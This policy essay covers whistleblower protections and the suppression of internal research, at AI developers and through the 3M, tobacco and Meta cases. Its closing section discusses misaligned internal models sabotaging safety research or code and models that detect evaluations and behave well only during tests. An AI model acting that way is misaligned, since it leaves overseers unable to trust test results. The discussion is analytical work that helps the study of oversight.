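A chilling effect occurs when people don't say things they are allowed to say because they fear the consequences. Even a fully justified dismissal can cause one, because the effect depends on what colleagues believe about the dismissal. Colleagues who know which rule the person broke can follow it and keep talking. Otherwise they have to guess, and the safest guess is to avoid anything that resembles what the person did. After October 2026, that could include ordinary conversations with METR.

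When few people know about a problem, fear causes a proportionally larger drop in the chance that anyone reports it. If ten employees notice the same fault and each has a 30% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 97%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 10%, the overall chance falls to 65%. If only two employees notice the fault, the same fear cuts the overall chance from 51% to 19%. Safety teams are small and their members specialise, so the two-person case is probably closer to their situation.

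The size of the effect at OpenAI is unknown. The main witnesses are the people it dismissed, who have an interest in the matter, although they also have friends still working there. NPR quoted Wang as warning that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". An employee who believes her has a reason to keep quiet, whether or not she is right about the company's motives.

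OpenAI could reduce the fear and still enforce its rules. It could give dismissed employees the specific charges in writing, have someone independent of their managers examine the evidence, and publish rules on what staff may discuss with outside evaluators. Korbak and colleagues asked for rules of that kind, and OpenAI says it agrees with their recommendations. A ban on dismissing anyone who has raised a concern would be a poor solution because it would protect people who leak secrets. A company that could not enforce its rules would also probably give its safety staff less information and let in fewer outside evaluators.

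## Secrecy agreements and the law that limits them

Someone who leaves an AI company can speak more freely than someone who stays, but only within the limits of the agreements they have signed. These agreements often combine several restrictions that differ in what they forbid and whom the person may still tell.

### Five kinds of restriction

| Restriction | What it forbids | What the person can usually still do |
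|---|---|---|
| Nondisclosure agreement (NDA) | Sharing specified confidential information with outsiders | Criticise the company using public facts |
| Non-disparagement clause | Criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts | Testify when a court orders it |
| Trade-secret claim | Disclosing valuable information that the company takes reasonable steps to keep secret | Report suspected lawbreaking in confidence to a government official or a lawyer |
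| Legal privilege | Revealing confidential discussions between the company and its lawyers about legal advice | Report the underlying facts, if no other restriction applies |
| Forfeiture of pay or equity | Nothing directly, but the person loses money by speaking | Speak and bear the loss |

A company can bring a trade-secret claim without a contract because state and federal law prohibit wrongful disclosure. Employees who break these laws risk a lawsuit or criminal charges, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. Since 2016, federal law has given employees immunity for confidential reports to officials or lawyers, but only if their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity therefore does not help an employee who thinks a legal product is dangerous.

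Legal privilege belongs to the company, so an employee cannot waive it. It covers what people told the lawyers and what the lawyers advised, but not the facts. An engineer may not repeat a lawyer's advice about a failed test, but privilege does not stop the engineer from reporting that the test failed. The distinction is harder to apply when lawyers run a technical investigation, because the company can argue that the findings are part of the legal advice.

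A secrecy agreement can keep employees quiet even if a court would refuse to enforce it. American courts generally uphold contracts between competent adults. They sometimes set an NDA aside for a whistleblower on grounds of public policy, but nobody can be sure beforehand that they will. Suppose an employee owns $2 million in company shares and sees a 10% chance of losing them by speaking out. The expected cost of speaking out is then $200,000, before any legal fees, and most of the benefit goes to strangers.

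### Jeffrey Wigand and Brown & Williamson

Jeffrey Wigand, a biochemist, became head of research at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson in 1989. He hoped to develop a less harmful cigarette, and he objected to the company's use of coumarin, a pipe-tobacco flavouring that had caused tumours in laboratory animals. The company dismissed him in March 1993. His severance pay and health cover depended on a confidentiality agreement, and he had a daughter with spina bifida who needed expensive treatment. Later that year, Brown & Williamson sued him, alleging that he had broken the agreement by discussing his severance terms with a colleague. To keep the benefits, he signed a stricter agreement that bound him for life.

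In August 1995 Wigand recorded an interview for *60 Minutes*, a news programme on the American network CBS. The network's lawyers feared that Brown & Williamson would sue CBS for inducing him to break his contract, a wrong known as tortious interference. Truth is a defence against libel, but it was much less clear that it would help against this claim. That November, *60 Minutes* broadcast a report on the tobacco industry without the interview.

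Later the same month, Wigand testified under oath at a deposition in Mississippi, which was suing the tobacco companies to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. A Kentucky court had ordered him not to disclose the company's secrets, so he risked jail when he returned home. He said that Brown & Williamson's former chief executive knew nicotine was addictive, despite having told Congress otherwise. He also described a company lawyer removing material from the minutes of a scientists' meeting. The Wall Street Journal published the testimony in January 1996, and CBS broadcast the interview on 4 February. Brown & Williamson dropped its suit against Wigand as part of the tobacco industry's 1997 settlement with the states.

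Wigand's secrecy agreement kept CBS silent for months, even though the network hadn't signed it, because the company could threaten to sue over it. The agreement was weaker against a court seeking his evidence. Wigand was fortunate that a state government was suing the industry and needed a witness. Without that case, he would have had to choose between staying silent and breaching his contract, which could have ruined him.

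### OpenAI's exit agreements

Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, after about two years, because he had lost confidence that it would build advanced AI responsibly. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* describes what followed. The company's exit papers included a non-disparagement agreement, and refusing to sign it put at risk his vested equity, the stake in the company he had already earned. The press estimated its value at $1.7 million to $2 million, and he said it was about 85% of his family's net worth. He refused to sign and told readers of the forum LessWrong that he wanted to be able to criticise the company in future, although he wasn't yet sure what he would say.

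On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms in Vox. People who signed could never criticise OpenAI, do anything that might damage its finances or reputation, or mention that the agreement existed. Departing employees had apparently faced such terms since 2017. The ban on mentioning the agreement probably mattered a great deal, because people leaving could not easily learn what others had done, and outsiders did not know that former employees might be keeping quiet to protect their shares.

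OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of the article's publication. The next day Sam Altman promised that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He apologised and said he had not known about the provisions that allowed it, but Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had known of and signed off on them. In a memo, OpenAI told former employees that it had never cancelled vested equity. If that is true, the threat may have kept people quiet for seven years without OpenAI ever carrying it out. OpenAI also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released people from existing ones, except where the obligation was mutual.

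On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from telling the public about risks. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, to set up anonymous ways to raise concerns, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish employees who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

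The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) prohibits agreements that discourage people from reporting securities violations to it. In July, whistleblowers from OpenAI complained to the SEC that the company's NDAs did this. Five senators then wrote to Altman about the agreements, but no SEC action has become public. The complaint was an awkward way to raise the issue because the SEC's rule could help an employee with evidence that OpenAI had misled investors about safety, but not one who only believed that a model was dangerous.

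Until May 2024, OpenAI therefore had much the same mechanism that had worked on Wigand. Both companies made silence a condition of keeping something the person's family could hardly do without. But OpenAI backed down within a day of bad publicity, whereas Brown & Williamson fought for years. One likely reason is that OpenAI had to keep recruiting from a small group of researchers who could easily work elsewhere and would not want to join a company that might take back their shares. Brown & Williamson was also defending itself against lawsuits that threatened the whole industry, so it had more to lose from what Wigand knew.

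### What former employees still cannot say

Kokotajlo kept the right to criticise OpenAI, but he still owed it confidentiality under the agreement he signed when he joined. Most people who leave an AI company are in the same position. They can say that a model's testing was inadequate, but usually can't publish the unreleased results that would persuade a sceptic. Current staff can also lose their jobs for breaking confidentiality rules. OpenAI gave the mishandling of sensitive information as its reason for the October 2026 dismissals.

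It is also unclear how many former employees know exactly what obligations they still have. More than 500 people may have signed OpenAI's exit agreements, according to a LessWrong post that AIWI cites, and only five have said publicly that the company released them. Most of the others may have had no reason to announce their release.

Anthropic had used similar terms in its severance agreements. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones. The AI Safety Index, a regular assessment by the Future of Life Institute, scores companies on whether they state explicitly that their agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety. By January 2026, Anthropic was the only company with full marks on this measure. OpenAI and Google each scored 7 out of 10, while Meta and xAI scored zero. These scores measure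 what companies have published, and a company with no statement may never have tried to silence anyone, but its employees can't be sure that their agreements allow whistleblowing.

### Why companies want confidentiality

AI developers have better reasons for secrecy than cigarette makers did. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and a competitor or foreign government that copied them would have the model without paying to develop it. The Institute for Law & AI points out that if a law protected every disclosure about advanced models, companies could get each other's weights and research secrets by hiring an employee who had access to them. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research.

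Some disclosures could also be dangerous. An employee who wants to warn the public that a model can help design a weapon may need to explain how, and the explanation could help someone design one. Attackers might learn which model to steal even from a less detailed warning.

These are good arguments for keeping weights, research methods and the details of dangerous tests from the public, but they are much weaker against a confidential report to a government office equipped to protect it. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, proposed a secure hotline or office for such reports, partly because it would reduce the risk of trade secrets reaching competitors. The office would need strong security, since it would hold sensitive information from several companies, and staff who could tell a serious warning from a mistaken one.

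Security does not justify banning criticism based on public facts. It can even be a reason to protect whistleblowers, because employees may be the first to notice that their company guards its technology badly, as some at OpenAI did.

### Dangers that break no law

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. Among the stronger ones is California's general statute, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, which protects employees of any company in the state who report a violation of any law, either to the government or to someone inside the company with the authority to deal with it. But a new technology can be dangerous long before legislators write rules for it. If a company releases a model after its own tests show that the model can help make a biological weapon, section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports the release only if the release breaks some law.

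Sayidali and colleagues apply the same point to the Hugging Face attack. If an employee had foreseen the attack and warned a government agency, it is unclear whether any law would have protected them, because the danger lay in a test that no rule clearly prohibited.

Legislators have solved this problem elsewhere by protecting employees who report a danger without requiring them to find a broken rule first. Federal government employees are protected when they reasonably believe they are disclosing a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", as Bullock and Arnold note. Railway workers can report hazardous conditions in good faith. Illinois protects employees in every industry who report serious dangers, and New York also protects reports of danger. But most leading AI developers have their headquarters in California.

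The Sarbanes-Oxley Act may also protect employees of publicly traded companies who disclose securities fraud or a breach of SEC rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. As with the complaint about OpenAI's NDAs, the employee would have to connect a safety problem to something investors had a right to know.

### California's SB 53

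California partly closed the gap in September 2025 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The act applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

Only "covered employees" are protected when they report a danger that breaks no law. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines them as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include losing control of a model, if this injures someone, and the theft of a model's weights, if this causes injury or loss of property. Most people who test models for dangerous abilities should qualify. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a broad reading could also include anyone who works on information security,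 while a narrow one might leave out some members of a safety team. Contractors do not qualify, although AI companies often use them to test models.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

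- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A cyberattack that a person directs does not count, however much damage it does. A model that contributed to hundreds of separate deaths might not count either, because no single incident would pass the threshold.

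Covered employees can take such a report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists or the public, even when the danger is imminent. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with directors at least quarterly. Employees can use the channel for any report made in good faith, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. An employee who reports an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore have no claim under this part of the law if the company identified them and retaliated.

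Within these limits, the protection is fairly strong. A developer may not enter into a contract that prevents a protected report, so an NDA cannot block one. In court, the employee only has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. This division of the burden of proof is sensible because the company holds most of the records that show why it acted. A judge can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on other employees.

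The fine for retaliation is $10,000, or 0.002% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large. Breaking the law's transparency rules can bring a fine of up to $1 million. A lawsuit by the employee is probably a stronger deterrent than the retaliation fine.

SB 53 also helps employees outside safety roles indirectly, because they can still report lawbreaking under section 1102.5 and the act created new ways for a developer to break the law. Developers may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large developers must also comply with their own published safety frameworks. If a framework clearly forbids releasing a certain kind of model, any employee in California can report such a release as a violation. If it says only that the company "may consider" a delay, there may be nothing illegal to report.

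This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. Bullock and Arnold had warned of a similar effect when a draft of the state's expert report on AI policy suggested protecting people who reported dangerous conduct that broke company policy. They argued that such a rule would discourage companies from adopting strong policies.

### Whether late amendments weakened SB 53

The San Francisco Public Press found that legislators rewrote the whistleblower rules between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed. Earlier drafts had covered every employee, as well as contractors, board members and corporate officers. Scott Wiener, the senator who sponsored the bill, said he could not recall the details of the changes. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise, saying that companies feared for their trade secrets and that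 if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly.

Critics make a strong case that SB 53 covers too few people. An engineer outside the safety team may be the only person to notice a fault. Gandhi's concern about trade secrets could justify limiting where people take their reports, but the law already does that. A confidential report to the attorney general is not much more likely to reach a competitor if it comes from an ordinary engineer than if it comes from someone on the safety team.

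The criticism of what employees can report is less convincing, because the enacted law covers foreseeable risks and requires reasonable cause, not proof. Tracy Rosenberg of the privacy group Oakland Privacy said a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much harm a fault would cause, and the Public Press listed warnings given before any harm as unprotected. But someone who tests a model and finds that it gives expert help with a biological weapon does not have to wait for an attack to report it. Still, the threshold of 50 casualties is high enough that a cautious employee may stay silent about a danger that is serious but hard to quantify.

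Some changes also made the bill stronger. An early version required a risk to more than 100 people, and the final version lowered that to 50. The early version also barred companies from using a "rule, regulation, or policy" to prevent whistleblowing, but it didn't mention contracts, so it might not have affected an individual NDA. The final version mentions contracts.

### The proposed federal law

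Republican Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Congress in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide, whatever their role, if they report violations of federal law involving AI or security lapses that might let someone steal a state-of-the-art system. It would also protect them if they report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of casualties.

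The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give employees the right to report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or their own managers, and they could not sign that right away in an NDA. Employees who proved retaliation could get their jobs back with double the lost pay. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* announced that 22 groups had endorsed the bill.

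*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) supports the bill but argues that the phrase about failing to respond appropriately is a serious flaw. No other federal whistleblower law contains it, and an employer could call almost any response appropriate, however superficial. The problem may be somewhat smaller than the paper suggests, because an employee would need only a reasonable belief that the company had failed to respond appropriately. But the bill does not define an appropriate response, so whistleblowers would be taking a risk until the courts settled its meaning.

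Gitau and colleagues also object that the bill does not mention equity. A researcher's shares can be worth far more than several years' salary, and courts disagree about how to treat shares an employee has not yet fully earned. They also want to protect public disclosure as a last resort, when other reports have failed or the danger is imminent. They think workers whose visas depend on their employer need explicit protection too, because losing a job can mean losing the right to stay in the country.

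In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The measure was still a proposal in August. House members introduced a separate bipartisan bill in October. According to *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, 2026), it would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies under the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer-protection agency.

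### Protection in the European Union

The European Union's general whistleblower directive of 2019, which each member state implements through its own law, protects employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff. They must have reasonable grounds to believe they are reporting a breach of EU law in a field the directive lists. Unlike SB 53, the directive also covers relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. This could matter in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

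Since August 2026 the directive has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale accidents or misuse. Releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards may therefore be illegal in the EU even when it would be legal in California, so the limitation to lawbreaking is less of a problem in the EU.

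The directive also protects people who go public, for instance through the press, if the authorities have received a report and failed to act in time, or if there is an imminent danger to the public interest. Neither an NDA nor a trade-secret claim can prevent a disclosure that meets the directive's conditions, but legal privilege can. The directive is of limited use to most safety staff at American companies. Someone who works in Paris or Dublin can rely on national law there, but a colleague employed and dismissed in California probably cannot.

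### One hazard, two employees

Suppose a large AI developer in California tests a new model and finds it can give expert-level help with a biological weapon. Managers plan to release it with filters that are easy to bypass. An evaluator who ran the test thinks many people could die. An engineer who works on the company's billing software reads the results on an internal page and reaches the same conclusion. The table shows whether each could safely report the plan to California's attorney general, and how the federal bill would treat a report to a federal agency.

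| Situation | Evaluator under California law | Engineer under California law | Either of them under the federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The release breaks no law | Protected | Not clearly protected | Protected, if they reasonably believe the company failed to respond appropriately |
| The release breaks the company's own published framework | Protected | Protected | Same as above, because a breach of state law alone would not be enough |
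| The model helps with ordinary explosives instead, and the release breaks no law | Not clearly protected | Not clearly protected | Same as above |

The engineer knows as much as the evaluator in the first case, but the engineer's job gives them less protection. Their best option may be to check whether the company has broken its framework or made a false public statement about the model. If it has done neither, the engineer could persuade the evaluator to make the report. If either of them went to a newspaper instead, neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect them.

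An outside evaluator who saw the same result would be worse off than both. SB 53 does not protect the staff of evaluation organisations, and the federal bill defines an employer as someone who pays a person for work. Outside evaluators often test models under unpaid partnerships with the developer. If one of them reported the danger, the developer could end their access to its models, and neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would forbid it. Gitau and colleagues propose extending the federal bill to anyone who has access to an unreleased model under a written agreement. This extension would matter more now that OpenAI has outside evaluators working on its premises.

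## Harms that only the company can measure

Whistleblower laws help an employee who has evidence of a danger, but they are much less useful if the company never collected the evidence or if nobody outside the company can check it. Researchers at 3M and Meta warned about harms that took years to appear and that their employers were best placed to measure.

### Four questions about a harm

How well outsiders can observe a harm depends on how soon it appears, whether anyone can trace it to the product, who holds the data, and whether an outsider can repeat the test.

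| Harm | How soon it appears | Traceable to the product? | Who holds the data | Can an outsider repeat the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O-ring failure | Within minutes | Yes | NASA and Thiokol | Yes, for the rubber |
| Smoking | After decades | Yes, by comparing smokers with non-smokers | Doctors have health records; companies have their own research | Yes, anyone can buy cigarettes |
| PFOS, the 3M chemical | After years or decades | With difficulty, because nearly everyone carries such chemicals | 3M alone for about twenty years, later also independent scientists | Yes, with expensive instruments |
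| Social media | After months or years | With difficulty, because teenagers are unhappy for many reasons | Mostly the platform | Partly: outsiders can survey users but can't experiment on the feed |
| AI model on public release | After minutes or years, depending on the harm | Often for a single answer, rarely for slow effects | The developer, though users can keep their own conversations | Largely, while the same version is available |
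| AI model in use only inside the company | The same | Only with good logs | The developer | No |

A warning about a slow harm can still succeed if outsiders can check it. Smoking kills slowly, but independent scientists could compare smokers with non-smokers and buy the product themselves. An objector's position is much weaker when the harm is slow and the company also controls the data, because colleagues then have to take either the objector's word or the company's. This was true of PFOS for most of the time 3M sold it.

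### Kris Hansen and the blood samples

In 1997 Jim Johnson, a senior scientist at 3M, asked Kris Hansen, a chemist who had been with the company for about a year, to find out whether an outside laboratory had made a mistake. 3M had hired the laboratory to measure PFOS in factory workers' blood. For comparison, the laboratory also tested Red Cross blood, which should have contained no PFOS, but it kept finding a contaminant. Hansen confirmed that the contaminant was PFOS. She told her story to Sharon Lerner for ProPublica's *How 3M executives convinced a scientist* (2024).

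Hansen's managers looked for errors in her work. One suggested her equipment was contaminated, so she cleaned the instrument and then the whole laboratory. Another had her check her syringes, bags and test tubes. 3M bought three more mass spectrometers, which identify molecules by weight, and her new boss, Dale Bacon, sent her to the manufacturer to repeat the tests there. She tested blood from hundreds of people and found PFOS in every sample. In 1998 a company epidemiologist brought her some vials, waited for her to report PFOS, then said the blood came from his horse. Hansen thought he was trying to humiliate her. She later found evidence that PFOS was spreading through the food chain, which could explain how it got into animals.

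Some of this doubt was reasonable. A contaminated instrument would also show PFOS in every sample, so Hansen needed blood that tested negative to rule out contamination. Some samples from rural China, where people rarely used 3M's products, tested negative, as did blood collected before 3M had created PFOS.

But others at 3M already knew the answer. In the 1970s, the academic scientists Donald Taves and Warren Guy found a fluorinated chemical in human blood and asked 3M whether its stain repellent Scotchgard might be the source. Richard Newmark, a 3M scientist, told Hansen that he had identified the chemical as PFOS at the time and that company lawyers had urged his laboratory not to admit it. Johnson told Lerner that he had also found PFOS in the general public's blood in the late 1970s and had known what Hansen would find. Taves and Guy could measure the chemical but could not identify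 its source without the company's help, and they eventually left the field.

In early 1999 Hansen presented her results to the chief executive. She remembers executives asking who had ordered the research and whom she had told. Afterwards, she says, Bacon told her that another scientist would lead the work on PFOS. She was to run only the experiments a supervisor requested, give the data only to that person, and not ask what the results meant. 3M also moved several members of her team. Bacon told Lerner that he didn't remember specifics, and 3M didn't answer most of Lerner's questions. Johnson's account closely matched Hansen's, and ProPublica reproduced Hansen's notes of the meeting with Newmark, so the main facts are fairly secure, though her description of the executives' mood comes from her memory.

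### Richard Purdy's resignation letter

Hansen specialised in detecting chemicals, and Richard Purdy studied their effects on wildlife. In his resignation letter of 28 March 1999, Purdy called PFOS the most insidious pollutant since PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 1999).

Most of the letter is about delay. Purdy had asked for seven months to hire risk consultants, without getting permission even to interview any. He had asked for nine months for a sample of the chemical to test, then learned that the division had apparently had one the whole time. His own preliminary assessment, based on PFOS levels in fish meal, suggested harm to sea mammals. The committee that decided what to report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted a validated measurement first and made it a high priority, but three months later nobody had taken one.

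Purdy also objected to what 3M told others. Its scientists had found PFOS in eaglets that had eaten only fish from remote lakes, which suggested that the chemical was spreading through the environment. 3M told the EPA only that PFOS was in the blood of animals. According to Purdy, the company also told project staff not to write down their thoughts or discuss issues by email, because of how their notes and emails might look in a lawsuit.

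Purdy left his letter open to attack by putting the probability of harm to sea mammals at more than 100%, which is impossible. He probably meant that their estimated exposure was above the level expected to harm them. He expressed a serious finding poorly, but 3M could have settled the matter by measuring the fish meal.

Purdy's resignation did not take effect as planned. On 21 April a 3M official wrote about Purdy's decision to stay, in another letter released by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. Purdy left in February 2000, according to Minnesota Public Radio (2005), three months before 3M announced it would stop making PFOS.

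### "No proven harm" as an answer

In May 1998 3M told the EPA that it had found PFOS in blood from around the United States. It added that the chemical had caused "no adverse effects" at the levels measured in its workers. Two years later its medical director told The New York Times that this was not a health issue and would not become one.

3M argued that because factory workers had more PFOS in their blood than the public did, other people were probably healthy if the workers were. This was reasonable, but it left out 3M's animal studies from the 1970s. In one, a daily dose of 4.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight killed a monkey within weeks. The dose was far above normal human intake, so the monkey's death did not prove that the public was in danger, but it was a good reason to do longer studies.

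Finding that a small group of workers is healthy also doesn't rule out a small risk to a whole country. Suppose a disease strikes one person in 1,000 each year, exposure in a factory doubles the risk, and the lighter exposure outside raises it by 10%. Among 1,000 workers, we would expect two cases in a year instead of one, a difference that could easily be chance. In a country of 280 million people, the lighter exposure would cause 28,000 extra cases a year.

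Few people inside 3M knew enough to challenge its answer that there was "no proven harm." Hansen knew that PFOS was in almost everyone's blood but not that it had killed laboratory animals. She told Lerner that she had been unwilling to contradict the medical director, and for years she repeated the company's assurances. Purdy did suspect harm but couldn't get the measurements he needed, and harm remained unproven partly because 3M had tested so little.

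Mother Jones' *Coming Clean* (2001) reports that 3M officials insisted they had acted promptly once they discovered that the chemicals had reached wildlife and the general public. Newmark's and Johnson's accounts make that hard to believe, since both date the discovery of PFOS in the public's blood to the 1970s. ProPublica reports that 3M gave up PFOS under pressure from the EPA. In 2024 the agency called PFOS likely to cause cancer and said no level was safe.

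### Meta's research on virtual reality

Frances Haugen's disclosures in 2021 showed how damaging Meta's internal research could be to the company. In 2025, two former Meta researchers told a Senate subcommittee that the company had responded by controlling the research.

In *Statement of Cayce Savage*, Savage (2025) described her work on children's safety in virtual reality (VR) at Meta. The company bought the headset maker Oculus in 2014 but hired nobody to study children's safety in its VR software until Savage started in 2022. A company lawyer reviewed her work and decided which studies she could do. She said she regularly saw and heard of children facing bullying and sexual approaches, but that Meta told her not to investigate the kinds of harm they suffered. She therefore could not tell senators what percentage of children experienced them.

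*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (Sattizahn, 2025) gives some figures for VR users in general. In one of his studies, 44% reported some harm in the previous three weeks, most often rudeness. Verbal sexual advances were reported by 23% of the women and 9% of the men. He testified that Meta then removed questions about emotional harm from his research because it considered the answers too risky to know. He also said that when his team's research in Germany found that adults had asked children for sex acts and nude photographs, Meta demanded that he erase the evidence.

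Meta called the claims "nonsense" based on selectively leaked documents. According to Fox News, the company said it had never had a blanket ban on research with young people and had approved nearly 180 studies at its VR division since the start of 2022, on issues including youth safety. A spokeswoman also said any deletion of data complied with American and European privacy laws, virtual.reality.news reported.

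The company denied a broader accusation than the one Savage and Sattizahn made. A company can approve 180 studies and still remove the most awkward questions from some of them. The point about privacy is stronger, because the law restricts what a company may collect about young children and can require it to delete a recording. But privacy would not normally prevent researchers from reporting, without names, that strangers had approached children. In written answers to senators, Sattizahn (2025) added that six current and former researchers had provided sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents. This makes the general pattern of control credible, though each lawyer's instruction may have had an explanation that the public has not seen.

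### What the 2026 trials and settlement established

Two juries found against Meta in March 2026. In New Mexico, the jury found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act, which at $5,000 each came to $375 million, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice. The state had argued that Meta knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about sexual exploitation on its platforms. In August, the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address harm to young people, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

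On 26 August Meta settled with nearly every state for up to $17.1 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that about $12 billion is guaranteed and that most of the rest depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar obligations. Meta must also limit how long and how late teenagers can use Instagram and Facebook, though a parent can lift the limits.

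The verdicts show that internal documents can help persuade a jury even when a harm is slow and has many possible causes, but they don't settle how much of teenagers' distress social media causes. The cases were mainly about Instagram and Facebook, so they leave open whether Meta's lawyers suppressed research on VR.

The independent auditor may be the most useful part of the settlement for future objectors inside Meta. The auditor can see raw data and internal documents, question staff, and take concerns directly to a committee of state attorneys general. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta has to write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the audit reports will apparently be confidential. Parents and independent researchers still won't see the data.

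### Why a company may stop measuring

The states' claims relied heavily on Meta's own research and communications, according to EPIC, a privacy group. A company that reads those judgments could decide to make its products safer, or to do less research. Philip Morris closed its nicotine laboratory partly because the results could hurt it in court, and 3M told its scientists not to write things down for much the same reason.

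Suppose a product has a 50% chance of doing serious harm. Fixing it would cost $200 million, and the people harmed would win $1 billion if they could prove the harm in court. If only the company can measure the harm, they have a 10% chance of winning without an internal study and a 50% chance with one. A company that does no study has an expected loss of $50 million. If it does the study, it will find harm half the time and pay for the repair, so its expected cost is $100 million, which is $50 million more than without the study.

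Now suppose outsiders can measure the harm themselves, so that they have a 50% chance of winning whether or not the company studies it. Skipping the study has an expected cost of $250 million, while the study and any repair still cost $100 million, so the company does better by finding out early. Outside measurement therefore also helps the company's own researchers, because it gives their employer a selfish reason to let them study the harm.

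3M had to tell the EPA about evidence of substantial risk, but a company with only that duty can avoid reporting by not looking for evidence. California's SB 53 is better designed in this respect because it requires large AI developers to assess catastrophic risks, including those from models they use internally.

AI companies publish far more about the dangers of their products than 3M did, but there are already complaints about slower harms. According to AIWI's summary of anonymous cases, OpenAI suppressed internal research on AI's negative economic effects while publishing work that an outside economist described as self-promotional. This is only weak evidence, because AIWI drew on public reports and did not ask the company for its side. The incentive to suppress research would be strongest for harms like lost jobs and lower wages, because they build up slowly and have many other causes.

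### Where hidden harms weaken dissent at AI companies

Safety staff often warn about events that have never happened. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) discusses models that help to build other models. If such a model were misaligned or compromised by an attacker, it could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt the training data of its successors. An employee who fears this has no previous accident to cite, and a manager can respond by listing every model that caused no disaster. That record is weak evidence, because even if each release carried a 5% risk of disaster, there would be about a one-in-five chance of getting through thirty releases without one.

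OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 suggests that the same warning is more persuasive once there is an accident to cite. Two employees had warned executives about poorly monitored tests, but the company made monitoring compulsory only after the attack on Hugging Face. An irreversible disaster would confirm such a warning too late for the company to act on it.

A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Tobacco and chemical researchers never had this problem, known as evaluation awareness, because a rat does not recognise an experiment and behave better as a result. Suppose staff think there is a 10% chance that a model would deceive its users. A well-behaved model always passes their test, and a deceptive one that can't recognise the test passes 20% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is deceptive falls to about 2%. If a deceptive model recognises the test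 three times out of four and then always behaves well, a pass lowers the chance only to about 8%.

Evaluation awareness makes good results less reassuring, but this may not help those who want to wait, because a pass still looks like evidence of safety and the objector can only suspect that the model behaved well because it detected the test. A manager can also dismiss a bad result by arguing that the model detected that the situation was artificial. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report how their internal models score on tests for evaluation awareness, and how well people can monitor the models' reasoning. With those figures, an objector could at least show how much weight a good result deserves.

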